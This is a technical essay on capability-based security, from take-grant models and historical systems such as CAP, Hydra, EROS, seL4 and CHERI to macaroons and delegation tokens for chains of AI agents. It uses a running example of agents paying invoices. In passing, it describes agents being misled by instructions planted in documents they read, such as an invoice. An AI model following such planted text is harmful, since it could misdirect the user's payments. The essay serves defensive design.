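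Suppose the orchestrator can grant rights to the payer but cannot take any from it, and wants a right that the payer holds. The two can still arrange it:

1. The orchestrator creates a new object, a sort of box, with take and grant rights over it.
2. It gives the payer the grant right over the box.
3. The payer grants its right to the box.
4. The orchestrator takes the right out of the box.

Rights can therefore flow both ways between two cooperating subjects, whichever way the take or grant right between them points. A program can determine whether a subject could obtain a right by checking whether anyone holds it and whether a suitable path of take and grant rights connects the holder to that subject. The conditions are stricter where the path runs through passive objects, which can't apply rules themselves. The program has to go through the graph only once, even though the parties can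 create any number of new objects.

This test assumes that every subject will do whatever helps the right to spread. That may be too pessimistic for human users, but it seems about right for agents, because the same injected text can mislead several of them. Bishop also describes an equally fast test for "theft", which assumes that the right's initial holders never give it away while everyone else cooperates.

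Take-grant is too crude to represent Mara's 500-euro limit. If the analyst models the wrapper as a subject that holds the account, the test treats the wrapper as able to give the account away, although its code never does. Fred Spiessens, Yves Jaradin and Peter Van Roy built a tool called SCOLL that models the behaviour of chosen objects. According to Miller, it has handled caretakers and several similar patterns.

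Another decidable class that Bishop mentions is relevant to agents because it restricts how subjects create other subjects. A child can never have more rights than its parent, and two different types of subject cannot create each other, even through their descendants. Claude Code doesn't meet the first condition, since a subagent with few tools can start one with more. It therefore falls outside this class, though its safety may still be decidable.

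### Three old objections

In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller and colleagues argue that capabilities differ from access control lists, can confine a program, and can be revoked, contrary to their long-standing reputation.

Access lists and capabilities differ in how access can change, as well as in the direction of their references. The belief that they are equivalent treats them as the columns and rows of one access matrix, but a matrix shows access at only one moment, and two systems with the same matrix can differ in who may change it and how. In practice, whoever controls a resource edits its access list, whereas a capability system lets each program manage the references it holds. Access lists also need a name for every party, which is awkward when parties keep appearing and disappearing, as with a subagent that exists for forty seconds. Real systems therefore list user accounts,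 which change slowly, and every program that a user starts gets that user's power.

This reply is convincing about the systems people use, but a little less convincing about what access lists could do in principle. Miller and colleagues list several differences, but they call only the separation of names from permission impossible to remove. They say the others hold "in practice", and they concede that Butler Lampson's original description of the matrix allowed a separate entry for each running process.

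#### Confinement

Lampson posed the confinement problem in 1973. A customer wants to use a service written by somebody she doesn't trust and be sure that it cannot leak the data she gives it. Miller compares this to buying a pocket calculator. The buyer may doubt its arithmetic, but she can see that no wires come out of the box, so she can safely enter her accounts.

Object-capability rules allow the same check in software. The manufacturer supplies only code, and the customer's own platform runs it with only the references she chooses. She knows the running program has no other connections because her platform created it. If the manufacturer instead offers her a service already running on his own machine, she can't see what else it is connected to. Anyone who uses a language model on a provider's servers has the same problem. Mara can confine the payer's tool calls on her side, but she can't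 learn from the rules what happens to the text she sends.

Earl Boebert argued in 1984 that a pure capability system could not enforce a common military policy. Under this policy, programs cleared for secret material may read less sensitive files but must not write to them, or secrets would leak downwards. His attack runs as follows:

1. A low-level program legitimately holds a capability to write to a low-level file.
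2. It stores a copy of that capability in the same file.
3. A high-level program, which may read the file, reads the capability out of it.
4. The high-level program uses the capability to write secrets into the file, where the low-level program can read them.

Miller and colleagues accept that the attack works on the system Boebert described. But the attack requires that capabilities can be sent anywhere data can, and in most capability systems, permission to read a file's data does not include permission to read capabilities stored in it. If no channel between the levels can carry capabilities, the attack fails at step 3.

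Miller later described an even smaller defence: two functions that share one variable. One function writes a whole number into the variable and the other reads it, so numbers can pass in only one direction and capabilities can't pass at all. Mara could connect the reader to the payer in much the same way, through a channel that accepts only an amount. The reader then couldn't use that channel to pass on a claim about the supplier's new bank.

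Miller and colleagues also cite a formal proof that separate controls on data and capabilities are enough for confinement. The proof concerned EROS, an operating system built on these rules. Shapiro (2004), one of its designers, pointed out in a talk that the proof covered the mechanism but not the code that implemented it.

Boebert's attack still succeeds in systems where capabilities are themselves strings of bits, and between separate computers, which can exchange only bits. If two machines share all their secrets, a third can't tell them apart, and Miller states that no method based on cryptography alone can prevent the attack. This matters for agents because they communicate mostly in text and can pass on any secret they can write down.

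#### Revocation

The third objection is true of a bare reference, because once the payer holds one, nobody else can remove it. A caretaker addresses this by giving the payer a reference to a forwarder that can later be disabled. When the forwarder stops working, the payer loses access, and so does anyone to whom it has passed the reference. Somebody has to put the caretaker in place before handing over the reference, because it can't be added later.

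According to Miller, critics kept declaring revocation impossible long after 1974 because they looked only at permissions. The payer still has permission to use the forwarder after revocation, so in that view nothing has been revoked. The same mistake can mislead an auditor. If Mara's accountant asks for a list of everything that holds a reference to the bank account, the list will include the wrapper but none of the three agents. Such a list reveals less about who can spend the firm's money as Mara follows good practice more closely.

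Revocation is also less certain across a network. If the caretaker runs on a remote machine and the connection fails, the order to revoke may never arrive, and access continues. Miller's remedy is a dead man's switch, which makes the caretaker disable itself when it loses contact for longer than a set time. Access can then outlast the order by at most that time.

Two participants in a 2015 exchange on a cryptography mailing list criticized these replies. Jerry Leichter praised the paper but complained that it "cheats a bit" by extending the capability model to answer claims that capabilities can't do something. Peter Gutmann was harsher. He thought one could demolish the "myths" about almost anything with carefully chosen examples and solutions that don't have to work in practice.

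Leichter's complaint is weaker than it looks for revocation, because a caretaker is an ordinary program that needs no new platform feature. It has more force for confinement, where the reply depends on the platform keeping capabilities separate from data. Gutmann questions whether such systems work once people deploy them, and no argument about models can settle that.

In the object-capability model, a program can pass a reference only to a program it can already reach, and what it passes can be a reference to another program, such as a caretaker. Miller and colleagues charitably explain the myths that confinement and revocation are impossible by noting that people often describe capabilities as keys that anybody can copy and give to anybody else. If capabilities worked that way, both really would be impossible.

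### Proxies and covert channels

None of this prevents one holder from acting for another, as Alice did when she sent Bob copies of a file. Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, describe two users, Baker and Charlie, who each have a private file and share a mailbox. Baker asks Charlie to copy Charlie's file into the mailbox, then reads the copy. A copy is good enough for most secrets, though it is slightly worse than the right to read the file, since Charlie might copy it badly and later changes won't appear. A third user, Abel, who can take rights from Baker, can also read the mailbox, even if Charlie thought he was writing only to Baker.

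Bishop and Snyder added rules for such transfers to the take-grant model and found that a program can still trace all of them in linear time. In practice, a cautious designer treats agents that can talk to each other as if each could do what the others can. If the reader can send text to an agent that controls the mailbox, the designer assumes that the reader can send email. To prevent this, the designer has to remove the connection or narrow it, as with the channel that carries only an amount.

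Lampson's problem also included covert channels, which are ways to signal through things not meant for communication. For example, a confined program might keep the processor busy or leave it idle at agreed moments, while a program elsewhere on the machine measures how fast its own work runs. No reference passes between them, so the drawing shows no connection. Miller explicitly excludes covert channels from his guarantee of confinement, which covers only communication through the system's official means. Mara's payer could also use a covert channel, by choosing the minute at which it pays. But an attacker would seldom need one while the agents can freely send each other messages in English.

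## Capability systems since 1966 and why few spread

Object-capability rules protect people only if a platform enforces them. Engineers have been building such platforms for about sixty years, and most of them worked. Few have many users today, although parts of them run on almost every phone and laptop.

### The first machines

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT proposed capabilities in 1966, and Shapiro (2004), in *Thinking About Capabilities*, credits them with the word. Their proposal was for computers that many people use at once. Each computation would have a list of capabilities, and each capability would point to an object, such as a block of memory, and specify what the computation could do with it. A program would refer to an object by its position in the list, so it couldn't refer to anything that wasn't on the list. A trusted supervisor program would keep the lists where ordinary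 programs couldn't edit them.

At Cambridge, Roger Needham and Maurice Wilkes began work in 1970 on CAP, a computer that enforced such lists in hardware. The aim, according to Needham and Walker (1977), in *The Cambridge CAP Computer and its protection system*, was for each module of a program to have access only to the data it needed. Henry Levy explains the mechanism in *The Cambridge CAP Computer*, a chapter of his 1984 book on capability machines. It is remarkably close to what a chain of agents needs:

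1. Processes (running programs) form a tree. Any process can start children and choose what each of them may use.
2. A child's capability contains no memory address. It leads to one of the parent's capabilities, and so on up to a single process at the top, which knows where everything is.
3. On each access, the machine follows this path upwards and allows only what every level allows.

A parent could write any entry into a child's tables without help from the operating system, because an entry could only lead to something the parent held. If the parent narrowed or cancelled its own capability, the change reached all its descendants, which Claude Code does not guarantee.

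Following the path was slow. Ordinary programs ran on the second level, where the machine might have to read four other items from memory before reading the one requested. CAP kept recent results in 64 fast registers to avoid repeating the work, but these were too few for a deep tree. Processes also had trouble passing capabilities to their siblings. The designers ended up using only two levels and decided they had overemphasised the tree. CAP entered service in 1976 and was useful at Cambridge for years, but it remained a research machine.

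The number of levels that caused CAP to fail would hardly slow a chain of agents. A processor reads memory millions of times a second, while an agent makes a tool call every few seconds. Software could check every level of the chain in far less time than the model takes to write the call.

Hydra, an operating system from Carnegie Mellon University, ran on a machine made of up to sixteen minicomputers. Wulf, Cohen and colleagues, in *HYDRA*, treated every resource, physical or virtual, as an object that programs reach through protected references. A program could remove rights from a capability before handing it to a procedure. In *The Hydra System*, Levy describes three unusual rights that the caller could take away:

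- Without the "modify" right, the procedure cannot change the object.
- Without the "environment" right, it cannot keep the capability after it finishes.
- If the caller removes the "unconfined" right from its capability for the procedure itself, the procedure cannot write to any object of its own, so it has nowhere to store what it has read.

An orchestrator could use all three on a subagent that reads strangers' invoices. In practice they were awkward to use, because some procedures couldn't work without the missing rights and the caller often couldn't tell in advance which ones. Cohen and Jefferson say in *Protection in the Hydra Operating System* that Hydra also had a revocation mechanism, although Levy counts it among the systems that never attempted one.

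The minicomputers had no hardware support for capabilities, so Hydra implemented them in software. Moving from one protected procedure to another took over 35 milliseconds. This gave programmers good reason to write a few large procedures with broad access, the opposite of what Hydra's designers wanted. Levy thinks Hydra's greatest shortcoming may have been that programmers at Carnegie Mellon didn't choose to use it. He quotes Butler Lampson and Howard Sturgis, who had built an earlier capability system at Berkeley. They admitted that they had drastically underestimated the work of making a kernel (the core of an operating system) usable by ordinary programmers, and thought Hydra's developers had made the same mistake. The university dismantled the machine in March 1980.

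### Intel's failure and IBM's success

In 1981, Intel released the iAPX 432, a processor that managed objects and capabilities in hardware. It sold badly. On small test programs it took 10 to 20 times as long as the VAX-11/780, a popular minicomputer, and critics of all kinds cited it in support of their own arguments.

Robert Colwell and colleagues examined the Intel 432's failure in a 1988 paper, which *Revisiting the Intel 432* (2008) and Smotherman's *Intel 432 (1975-1985)* summarise. The compiler put every function in its own protected context, so every function call switched contexts, even where no protection was needed. Weaknesses in the compiler reduced the chip's throughput by 25 to 35%, and weaknesses in the instruction set reduced it by another 5 to 10%. The chip also had no registers and no data or instruction cache, so it had to fetch nearly everything from slow memory. The only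 constants an instruction could contain were 0 and 1.

Colwell concluded that "artifacts and not... concepts" largely determined the 432's performance, and in 1995 he was still correcting engineers who blamed its object orientation. But according to Smotherman, Colwell's own analysis found that the 432's style of object orientation would still make it two to three times slower after a long list of repairs. *Revisiting the Intel 432* adds that the object model took up chip space, which led the designers to leave out the caches and registers.

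IBM did much better with the System/38, which it announced in 1978. Each capability took up 16 bytes, and hidden tag bits marked it as genuine. In *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures*, Levy calls it the only system in his book that tried to support revocation, which it did by relying on the user's identity. Some of its capabilities contained no rights. When a program used one, the machine looked up the rights in a user profile, where the object's owner could change them later. The owner could also find out who had access, which was difficult on most capability systems. But such a capability could give different users different rights, so programs could not always share it.

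IBM sold the machine's successor as the AS/400 for many years, and still sells a descendant of its operating system as IBM i. Customers bought the AS/400 to run their businesses, and few had to think about capabilities. It was the most successful capability computer, though it controlled access partly through access lists.

### KeyKOS, EROS and seL4

Norm Hardy was the chief architect of KeyKOS, which came from Tymshare, the company where a customer overwrote the billing records. It ran on IBM mainframes in the 1980s and regularly saved the whole system's state to disk, including every program's capabilities, so that work could resume after a crash. It did commercial work, but the firm set up to sell it found few customers, and KeyKOS is no longer in use.

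EROS carried the design over to ordinary PCs. Shapiro, Farber and Smith (1996), in *Consistency Management in the EROS Kernel*, fitted the privileged code into less than 64 kilobytes. Three years later, Shapiro, Smith and Farber timed a version of the system against Linux on a 400 MHz PC:

| Operation | EROS | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a short message through a pipe | 5.66 µs | 8.34 µs |
| Move a gigabyte through a pipe | 3.56 s | 3.85 s |
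| Create a process | 0.66 ms | 1.92 ms |
| Switch between processes | 1.19 µs | 1.26 µs |
| Give a program more memory | 20.4 µs | 31.7 µs |
| Handle a page fault | 3.67 µs | 67 µs |
| Make the simplest call to the kernel | 1.6 µs | 0.7 µs |

(A page fault occurs when a program touches memory that isn't yet in place. For that row they used an older version of Linux, because the current one had a bug that made it even slower.)

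EROS was slower only on the simplest call, because every call to its kernel goes through a capability and the checks that come with it. The designers chose these tests, and none of them is a whole application, so the table doesn't show that EROS would have run whole applications faster. The results are still hard to reconcile with the belief that capabilities must make a system slow.

EROS also included a program called the constructor, which assembles other programs and can report to a customer whether a new one would have any channel to the outside that she hasn't approved. Its designers proved this confinement mechanism sound, although their proof did not cover the code. CapROS, a small open-source project, continues EROS, but neither has been widely used.

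Researchers in Sydney extended the proof to code with seL4, a small kernel. *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, by Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, proves two properties of the kernel's C code, not just of a model of it. Integrity limits what a program can write to, and authority confinement limits how authority can change over time. A proof-checking program verified every step. The proof does not tell a designer how much authority to grant, and seL4 will enforce a policy that gives a program too much.

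Engineers now use seL4 mainly inside other products, including aircraft and cars, where the manufacturer picks a limited set of programs to run and a failure can kill someone. Hardly anyone uses seL4 on a desktop computer.

### Capabilities for code that already exists

Capsicum, which researchers at Cambridge and Google published in 2010, left Unix in place and added an optional capability mode. A program starts normally and opens whatever it needs. It can narrow what each open file allows, and then it makes a call named `cap_enter`. From then on it cannot open anything by its global name, but it can use what it already holds and whatever other programs hand it. The designers reported how much code they had to change:

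| Program | Lines changed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| dhclient, which sets up a network connection | 2 | It already separated its privileged work |
| tcpdump, which displays network traffic | 8 | It opens its inputs first and then only reads them |
| Chromium, a web browser | About 100 | It already ran web pages in separate processes |
| gzip, which compresses files | 409 | Its designers had to split it in two |

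For comparison, Chromium's sandbox for Windows needed more than 22,000 lines. In capability mode, even tcpdump, one of the easy cases, could no longer show the names of other computers, because the standard library it used for this reads a settings file by name. This was a surprise because tcpdump's own code didn't refer to the file. FreeBSD, a free version of Unix, has included Capsicum by default since 2014, and a number of its utilities use it. Google tried to bring it to Linux, but the main kernel never included it.

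In *Capabilities Revisited*, Neumann and Watson (2010) acknowledged that capabilities had seen relatively little use in general-purpose computing, and announced that SRI International and Cambridge would build a new system from the hardware up. This work produced the CHERI processor design, in which every pointer (the value a program uses to refer to a place in memory) can be a capability with its own limits and permissions. A hidden tag marks each capability as genuine, as on the System/38, and the processor clears the tag if a program tampers with the pointer.

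CHERI requires few changes to existing code. In a 2021 trial on about six million lines of desktop software, engineers changed roughly 0.026% of the lines. But with so few changes, programs mainly gain memory protection. Unless the operating system changes too, a program compiled for CHERI can still open by name any file its user can. Esswood's *CheriOS* describes a system for this hardware that treats every component, including the operating system itself, as actively malicious. Arm released prototype boards in 2022, and a few smaller companies have since offered designs for embedded chips, but as of 2025 no mainstream phone or server processor included CHERI.

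### Languages and newer platforms

A programming language can enforce the same rules without special hardware. E, which dates from 1997, does this and also lets programs safely send references to programs on other machines. E never had many users, but its ideas spread to JavaScript, where the need was greater because web pages often include code from strangers, which can normally do anything the page can.

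Google's Caja, from 2008, rewrote such code so that it could use only the objects that the page gave it. Google used Caja in several of its own products and retired it in 2021. By then, partly because of people who had worked on Caja, JavaScript had gained features that made most of the rewriting unnecessary. Hardened JavaScript builds on those features. It freezes the built-in objects that all code shares, so that one module can't corrupt them for another, and it starts each module with no access to files or the network. MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, uses it to restrict third-party code, and some developers now run agents on it.

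Fuchsia, an operating system from Google, starts each program with a set of references called handles and has no file system that every program can see. Since 2021 it has run on Google's Nest Hub home displays, where Google controls nearly all the software. WASI is a standard interface between programs in WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled code, and the host systems that run them. A program can open a file only inside a directory that its host has already opened for it. Server platforms and plug-in systems use WASI, and programmers can compile a lot of ordinary C code for it. When that code tries to open a file by name, a library checks whether the file belongs to one of the program's directories and, if so, opens it from there.

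### What held capability systems back

Slow early machines did some lasting damage to the reputation of capability systems, but speed is no longer a barrier. Levy wrote in 1984 that capability systems probably had no inherent reason to perform worse than conventional ones, and he blamed their slowness on peculiar designs and unsuitable hardware. The EROS timings support his view. The old objections about revocation and confinement had also hurt the reputation of capabilities.

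Existing software was a bigger problem. Ted Ts'o (1999), a Linux developer, explained why in a mailing-list discussion of EROS, *Re: Some very thought-provoking ideas about OS architecture*. In a pure capability system, the standard Unix calls for opening, deleting and renaming files, and for accepting network connections, would all need an extra argument to supply the capability. Ts'o liked the added security, since a program could no longer use an administrator's power by accident. But the system would lose all the existing Unix tools, and he thought being able to reuse them was one reason Linux had become popular so quickly. A compatibility layer could run the old programs, but in his view they would get none of the benefits of capabilities inside it. The system's developers would then have to persuade everyone else to rewrite their programs.

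People who liked EROS had the same worry. A passage headed *EROS* in a programming book called it "a very promising system" but described porting existing code to use its capabilities properly as almost impossible.

WASI is evidence that Ts'o was too pessimistic about compatibility layers. An old program running inside one can still mix up two files it holds, but it can't reach anything its host hasn't supplied. His larger point has held up well. Unlike EROS, the systems that found steady use either came with most of their software (IBM's machines, the Nest Hub, the products that contain seL4) or could run old programs nearly unchanged (Capsicum, CHERI).

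New code also takes more work to write. On Unix, a function deep inside a program can record an error by opening the log file by name. Under capability rules, every function in the chain of calls leading to it has to pass along a reference to the log, and a programmer has to decide which functions should have it. Splitting gzip in two took about fifty times as many lines of code as confining tcpdump. Hydra's callers also had to guess what a procedure would need before they ran it.

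Most capability systems were also difficult to audit. An access list shows who may use a file, but Levy found that it was hard to work out who had access to an object in these systems. This made deleting objects harder too, because the system first had to check that nobody held a capability for the object, which could mean searching all the stored capabilities.

Access lists can also obscure who is responsible for sharing access, as Bucci and colleagues show with an example. Alice lets Bob read a file. Bob wants to work on it with Carol, so he asks Alice to add her to the list. The log then shows that Alice gave Carol access but not that Bob asked for it. If Carol misuses the file, Alice may not know whom to hold responsible. A chain of delegated capabilities would lead back through Bob, provided somebody had recorded each hand-over.

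Designers who didn't want to decide in advance what a program might need often had the system ask the user when the time came. According to Bucci and colleagues, a user tends to start out suspicious of an agent and grant it very little access. When the agent asks for more, she considers each request and nearly always says yes. After a while she clicks OK without reading, and eventually she grants a lot of access at once to stop the interruptions. Capability systems don't require such questions, but they create more occasions for them because they divide authority into smaller pieces.

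Above all, few people had much reason to switch to capabilities for a long time. Bucci and colleagues trace identity-based control back to when each user brought a box of punched cards to the computer centre and had the whole machine while the program ran. The first shared systems tried to preserve that isolation, and sharing was added later as an exception. When sharing didn't work, people improvised. If Alice is away and Carol needs a file, Bob will probably give Carol his password. People don't see the risk in this until something goes wrong.

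Incentives were probably decisive on personal computers, though nobody seems to have measured how much they mattered. A user's programs mostly did what she asked, so giving them all her authority looked harmless. A buyer comparing two systems could see which one ran her software, but not which one would limit the damage from a later attack.

### The parts that did spread

The best-known capability in Unix is the descriptor, a small number that the kernel gives a program when it opens a file or a network connection. The program then uses that number to refer to the file or connection. Few programmers call descriptors capabilities, but Shapiro lists those for files and sockets as such. Another program can't gain access by guessing the number, because each process has its own table of descriptors and the kernel keeps the tables. A process can pass a descriptor to its children or send it to another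 program. Descriptors spread because programmers found them convenient, and a program that used them could still open more files by name. Capsicum's main contribution was to remove that ability.

File pickers let a system grant access without asking the user a separate question. On a Mac, a word processor that runs in a sandbox (an environment that limits what a program can reach) cannot look through the user's documents. When the user wants to open one, a trusted part of the operating system displays the list of files and gives the word processor access to the one she chooses. She would have had to choose a file anyway, so the security requires no extra effort, and there is no warning for her to ignore. A web page that accepts uploads works in much the same way, because it receives the file she picks and no information about the others. Researchers working with E had shown early versions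 of this design, which they called a powerbox, and Apple uses the same word.

Browsers and phones made sandboxes common. Chromium runs each website's code in a process that can't open files and must request whatever it needs from a more trusted process. Phones keep apps away from each other's data, and an app needs permission to use the camera or address book. In both cases a company could impose the rules. Phones had little existing software that the rules could break, and anyone who wanted to sell apps had to accept them. Browser makers could rebuild their own program without requiring any changes to websites.

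These partial forms have a common limit. A phone separates one app from another, but all the code inside an app, including code from advertisers, usually shares the app's permissions. If Mara's three agents ran inside one app, the phone would treat them as a single program.

### Which barriers remain for agents

Bucci and colleagues argue that agents have made the old compromise untenable, partly because agents make different kinds of mistakes from people, and make them much faster. Semgrep also argues that it is time to adopt capabilities. Semgrep sells security products, so its enthusiasm is unsurprising, but the argument about incentives is good. It is much harder to assume that an agent will mostly do what its user asks than to assume this of other programs, because an agent may follow instructions in a document it reads, such as an invoice.

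Nobody has tested how the other barriers apply to agents, so any judgment about them has to rest on the record of earlier capability systems. Existing software looks like a smaller problem for agents' tools than it was for operating systems, because the common standards for connecting tools are only a few years old. A developer can still decide whether a payment tool takes an account number as text or a reference to one approved payee. This advantage shrinks with each new tool that accepts plain names and looks them up with its own credentials, because somebody will have to change that tool later.

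Language models should also reduce the work of connecting components. Splitting a program like gzip, or passing a reference down through twenty functions, is tedious but easy to specify, and a coding agent can do much of it. Someone still has to review the result, because models have learned from far more programs that open files by name than programs that receive files already opened. When a test fails because a component lacks access, the quickest fix is to give it more access. An automatic check that a change adds no new connections would help, and would be easier to write than a check that the code is correct.

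Other barriers seem at least as high as before. A coding agent's most useful tool is the shell, which gives it access to all the Unix software that relies on ambient authority. A developer can confine the shell to one folder, but programs still have ambient authority within that folder. Predicting which permissions a program will need is also harder than it was on Hydra. A conventional program's code sets out its steps in advance, but, as Bucci and colleagues point out, an agent works out its method as it goes, so the smallest sufficient set of permissions changes during the task. If agents ask for each additional permission, users will stop paying attention to the requests even sooner than they did with apps.

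The services behind the tools will probably change last. Mara's bank and her mail provider recognise accounts and passwords, and they have thousands of other customers to consider. Semgrep proposes a gradual migration for connections between agents:

1. Services announce which narrow grants they can issue, and clients may ignore the announcement.
2. Services accept a capability with each call, but a call without one still works under the old rules.
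3. Services refuse any call that lacks a valid capability.

Older services would get a wrapper with a label warning of weaker guarantees. The plan handles compatibility sensibly, but its second stage, which could easily last for years, protects only agents that behave well, because a misled agent can leave the capability out.

Until the bank issues narrow grants, a wrapper like `make_payment` can substitute for them, a large advantage over anything EROS could offer its users in 1999. But the safety of the firm's whole balance then depends on one small program and one stored password, on a machine where the same user may be running an agent with a shell. If that agent can read the password file, it can get into the account without the payment capability.

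## Signed tokens that can be narrowed at each hop

If Mara's bank issued narrow grants itself, nobody would need that stored password. But the bank can't give her agents the kind of in-memory reference described so far, which is unforgeable only because one trusted platform runs all the programs. The bank, Mara's computer and the company that hosts the payer each run their own software and can exchange only bits, which anyone can copy or make up. So the bank has to be able to tell from a message alone whether it granted the authority claimed in it.

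Web services usually authorize requests with a bearer token, a hard-to-guess string that the service accepts from anyone who sends it. Login cookies, API keys and most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens. OAuth is the standard that lets a user connect one company's software to her account at another without sharing her password. An OAuth authorization server asks the user for consent, then issues an access token with certain scopes, such as `files:read`.

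If the orchestrator gives its bearer token to the payer, the payer can do everything the token allows. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes three ways to pass on less authority. The orchestrator can keep the token and relay each request itself, much as the `make_payment` wrapper does. It can ask the bank for a new, narrower token. Or, if the token is a macaroon, it can narrow the token without contacting anyone.

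### How a macaroon works

Macaroons use HMAC, a keyed hash that turns a key and a message into a short string. The same key and message always produce the same string. Nobody can produce the right string for a new message without the key, and the string doesn't reveal the key.

Suppose the bank creates a secret root key, K, for Mara's grant. Each line below uses the result of the previous line as its key:

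```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "grant 7731")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "only to the supplier's account, at most 500 euros")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "at most 430 euros")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "before 17:00 today")
```

1. The bank computes `s0` and `s1`. It sends the orchestrator the identifier (grant 7731), the restriction and `s1`, but not `s0`.
2. The orchestrator learns that the invoice is for 430 euros. It computes `s2` and sends the payer the identifier, both restrictions and `s2`.
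3. The payer starts a helper to submit the payment. It adds a time limit, computes `s3` and passes on the identifier, all three restrictions and `s3`.

Every holder can read all the restrictions, which Birgisson and colleagues call caveats, but receives only the latest signature. When the helper asks the bank to pay 430 euros, it attaches its macaroon. The bank uses the identifier to look up K, recomputes the four lines and compares the resulting `s3` with the one it received. It then tests each caveat against the request, and pays only if the signatures match and every caveat holds.

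A misled helper can't remove the time limit, because that requires `s2`, which it can't work out from `s3`. If it changes 430 to 4,300, the bank's calculation gives a different signature. It can validly add the caveat "at most 4,800 euros", but the other limits still apply. The bank never has to decide whether one caveat is narrower than another, because an extra condition can never permit more.

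Even with the caveats, `make_payment` needs its running total. The bank checks each request separately, so the helper could pay 430 euros several times before 17:00 unless the bank also adds up all payments made under grant 7731, including those by other subagents that share the grant.

A caveat can also demand proof from someone else. The orchestrator might require Mara's accounting system to confirm that she has approved the invoice:

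1. The orchestrator picks a fresh key. It encrypts the key and the condition for the accounting system, encrypts the key again under the macaroon's current signature, and puts both in the caveat.
2. The accounting system checks the condition and uses the fresh key to create a second, small macaroon as proof.
3. The payer's software ties the proof to the payment macaroon, so that no other service that receives it can reuse it, and sends both to the bank.
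4. The bank recomputes the signature, recovers the fresh key and checks the proof.

The bank needs no relationship with the accounting system. The computation is also fast. In a Python prototype that Birgisson and colleagues timed, adding a caveat took 55 microseconds and verifying a macaroon took 96.

The main weakness of a macaroon is that checking it requires the root key, and anyone with the root key can create a macaroon with no caveats. This is fine as long as the bank checks its own tokens. If it wants another company to check them, it has to trust that company with the power to issue them.

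### Chains that other companies can check

Public-key signatures avoid this problem because the signer uses a private key, and verifiers need only the matching public key, which can be given to anyone. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version of macaroons, and Biscuit, a token format from the Eclipse Foundation, works similarly. The issuer signs the first block of a Biscuit together with a fresh public key, and gives the holder the matching private key. To narrow the token, the holder uses that private key to sign another block containing another fresh public key, then passes on the token with only the newest private key. Biscuit's restrictions are written in a variant of Datalog, a small logic language, so every verifier has to run a logic engine.

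UCAN, which Bucci and colleagues list among the delegation technologies suitable for agents, addresses each delegation to the recipient's public key. The recipient must sign with the matching private key to use the delegation or pass it on, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without that key.

OAuth has its own method, token exchange, which RFC 8693 standardized in 2020. The orchestrator sends its token to the authorization server and requests a narrower one for the payer. The server can refuse, keep a log and apply the latest policy, but it must be reachable each time an agent delegates.

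| Mechanism | Who narrows the token | Who can check it | What a thief needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaroon | Any holder, offline | A service with the root key | A copy of the token |
| Biscuit | Any holder, offline | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Usually a copy of the token |
| UCAN | The named recipient, offline | Anyone who has the chain and trusts its first key | The recipient's private key |
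| OAuth token exchange | The authorization server | Services that trust that server | A copy, unless the server ties the token to a key |

Public-key signatures are slower than HMACs. Birgisson and colleagues measured 458 microseconds for an RSA signature and 2.8 for an HMAC. The difference could matter to a service that handles thousands of requests a second, but it is negligible for a single agent.

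### A draft standard for agents

A proposal for agents combines offline narrowing with OAuth's formats. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's standards, in March and revised it in June. Each token lists the tools that its holder may call and the values that each argument may take. Slightly simplified, the token that the orchestrator makes for the payer might look like this:

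```
jti            token-2
iss            fingerprint of the orchestrator's key
cnf            the payer's public key
iat, exp       14:00, 14:10
del_depth      1
del_max_depth  1
par_hash       hash of the orchestrator's token
tools
  pay
    account    exact: the supplier's account on file
    amount     range: from 0.01 to 430
```

`jti` is the token's identifier, `iss` identifies the signer, and `iat` and `exp` are the times of issue and expiry. `del_depth` is the number of delegations so far, and `del_max_depth` is the maximum allowed. They are equal here, so the payer cannot create a further token. The orchestrator's token has depth 0, no `par_hash`, a signature from the bank's authorization server and a limit of 500 euros. The minimum amount rules out negative payments, as the test in `make_payment` did.

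If a token restricts any argument of a tool, a call to that tool must supply exactly the arguments that the token lists, so the payer can't leave out `account` or add an unlisted argument. But a tool with no restrictions listed accepts any arguments, so an author who forgets to set limits for `pay` has authorised every payment.

A macaroon keeps all the old caveats and adds new ones, but this format has each token state its permissions afresh. A verifier must therefore compare every token with its parent. The child may list only tools that the parent lists, and each of its constraints must subsume the parent's, which here means that every value the child accepts is one the parent would accept. There are usually too many values to try one by one, so the June draft sets fixed rules for nine types of constraint:

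| Type | What it accepts | How a child can narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| `exact` | One value | It can only keep the same value |
| `range` | Numbers within bounds | Tighten the bounds or choose one number inside them |
| `one_of` | Values on a list | Remove values or choose one |
| `not_one_of` | Values not on a list | Exclude more values |
| `contains` | Lists that include certain items | Require more items |
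| `subset` | Lists made only of allowed items | Allow fewer items |
| `wildcard` | Anything | Use any other type |
| `all` | Values that meet every nested constraint | Tighten or add constraints |
| `any` | Values that meet at least one nested constraint | Tighten or remove alternatives |

The rules reject any combination they don't explicitly permit, even if it is harmless. For example, a child that allows only the amounts 200 and 230 is narrower than a parent that allows anything up to 500, but the draft has no rule for a `one_of` under a `range`, so verification fails. This is somewhat inconvenient for the agent, but less serious than accepting a child wider than its parent, which would defeat the purpose of the chain.

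The March version, also by Niyikiza, had thirteen types. The June version dropped file-name patterns, regular expressions, negation and expressions in CEL, a small language for writing conditions. These are easy to test against a value but hard to compare with each other. Suppose the parent's condition is `amount <= 500` and the child's is `amount <= 500 && amount > 0 || true`. The child's condition is always true, even though it starts with the parent's limit, because CEL applies "and" before "or". The March version prevented this with strict rules about copying the parent's text and adding brackets. The June version still lets people register new types, but each needs a comparison method that always finishes, never accepts a wider child and gives the same answer in every implementation.

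To check a payment, the bank (or another company acting for it) needs the chain of tokens and the issuer's public key:

1. It checks the issuer's signature on the orchestrator's token.
2. It checks that the key named in the orchestrator's token signed the payer's token, and that the payer's token contains the right `par_hash` and expires no later than its parent.
3. It compares the two tokens' tools and constraints.
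4. It checks the requested payment against the payer's token.
5. It checks a fresh signature from the payer over the tool's name and the exact arguments.

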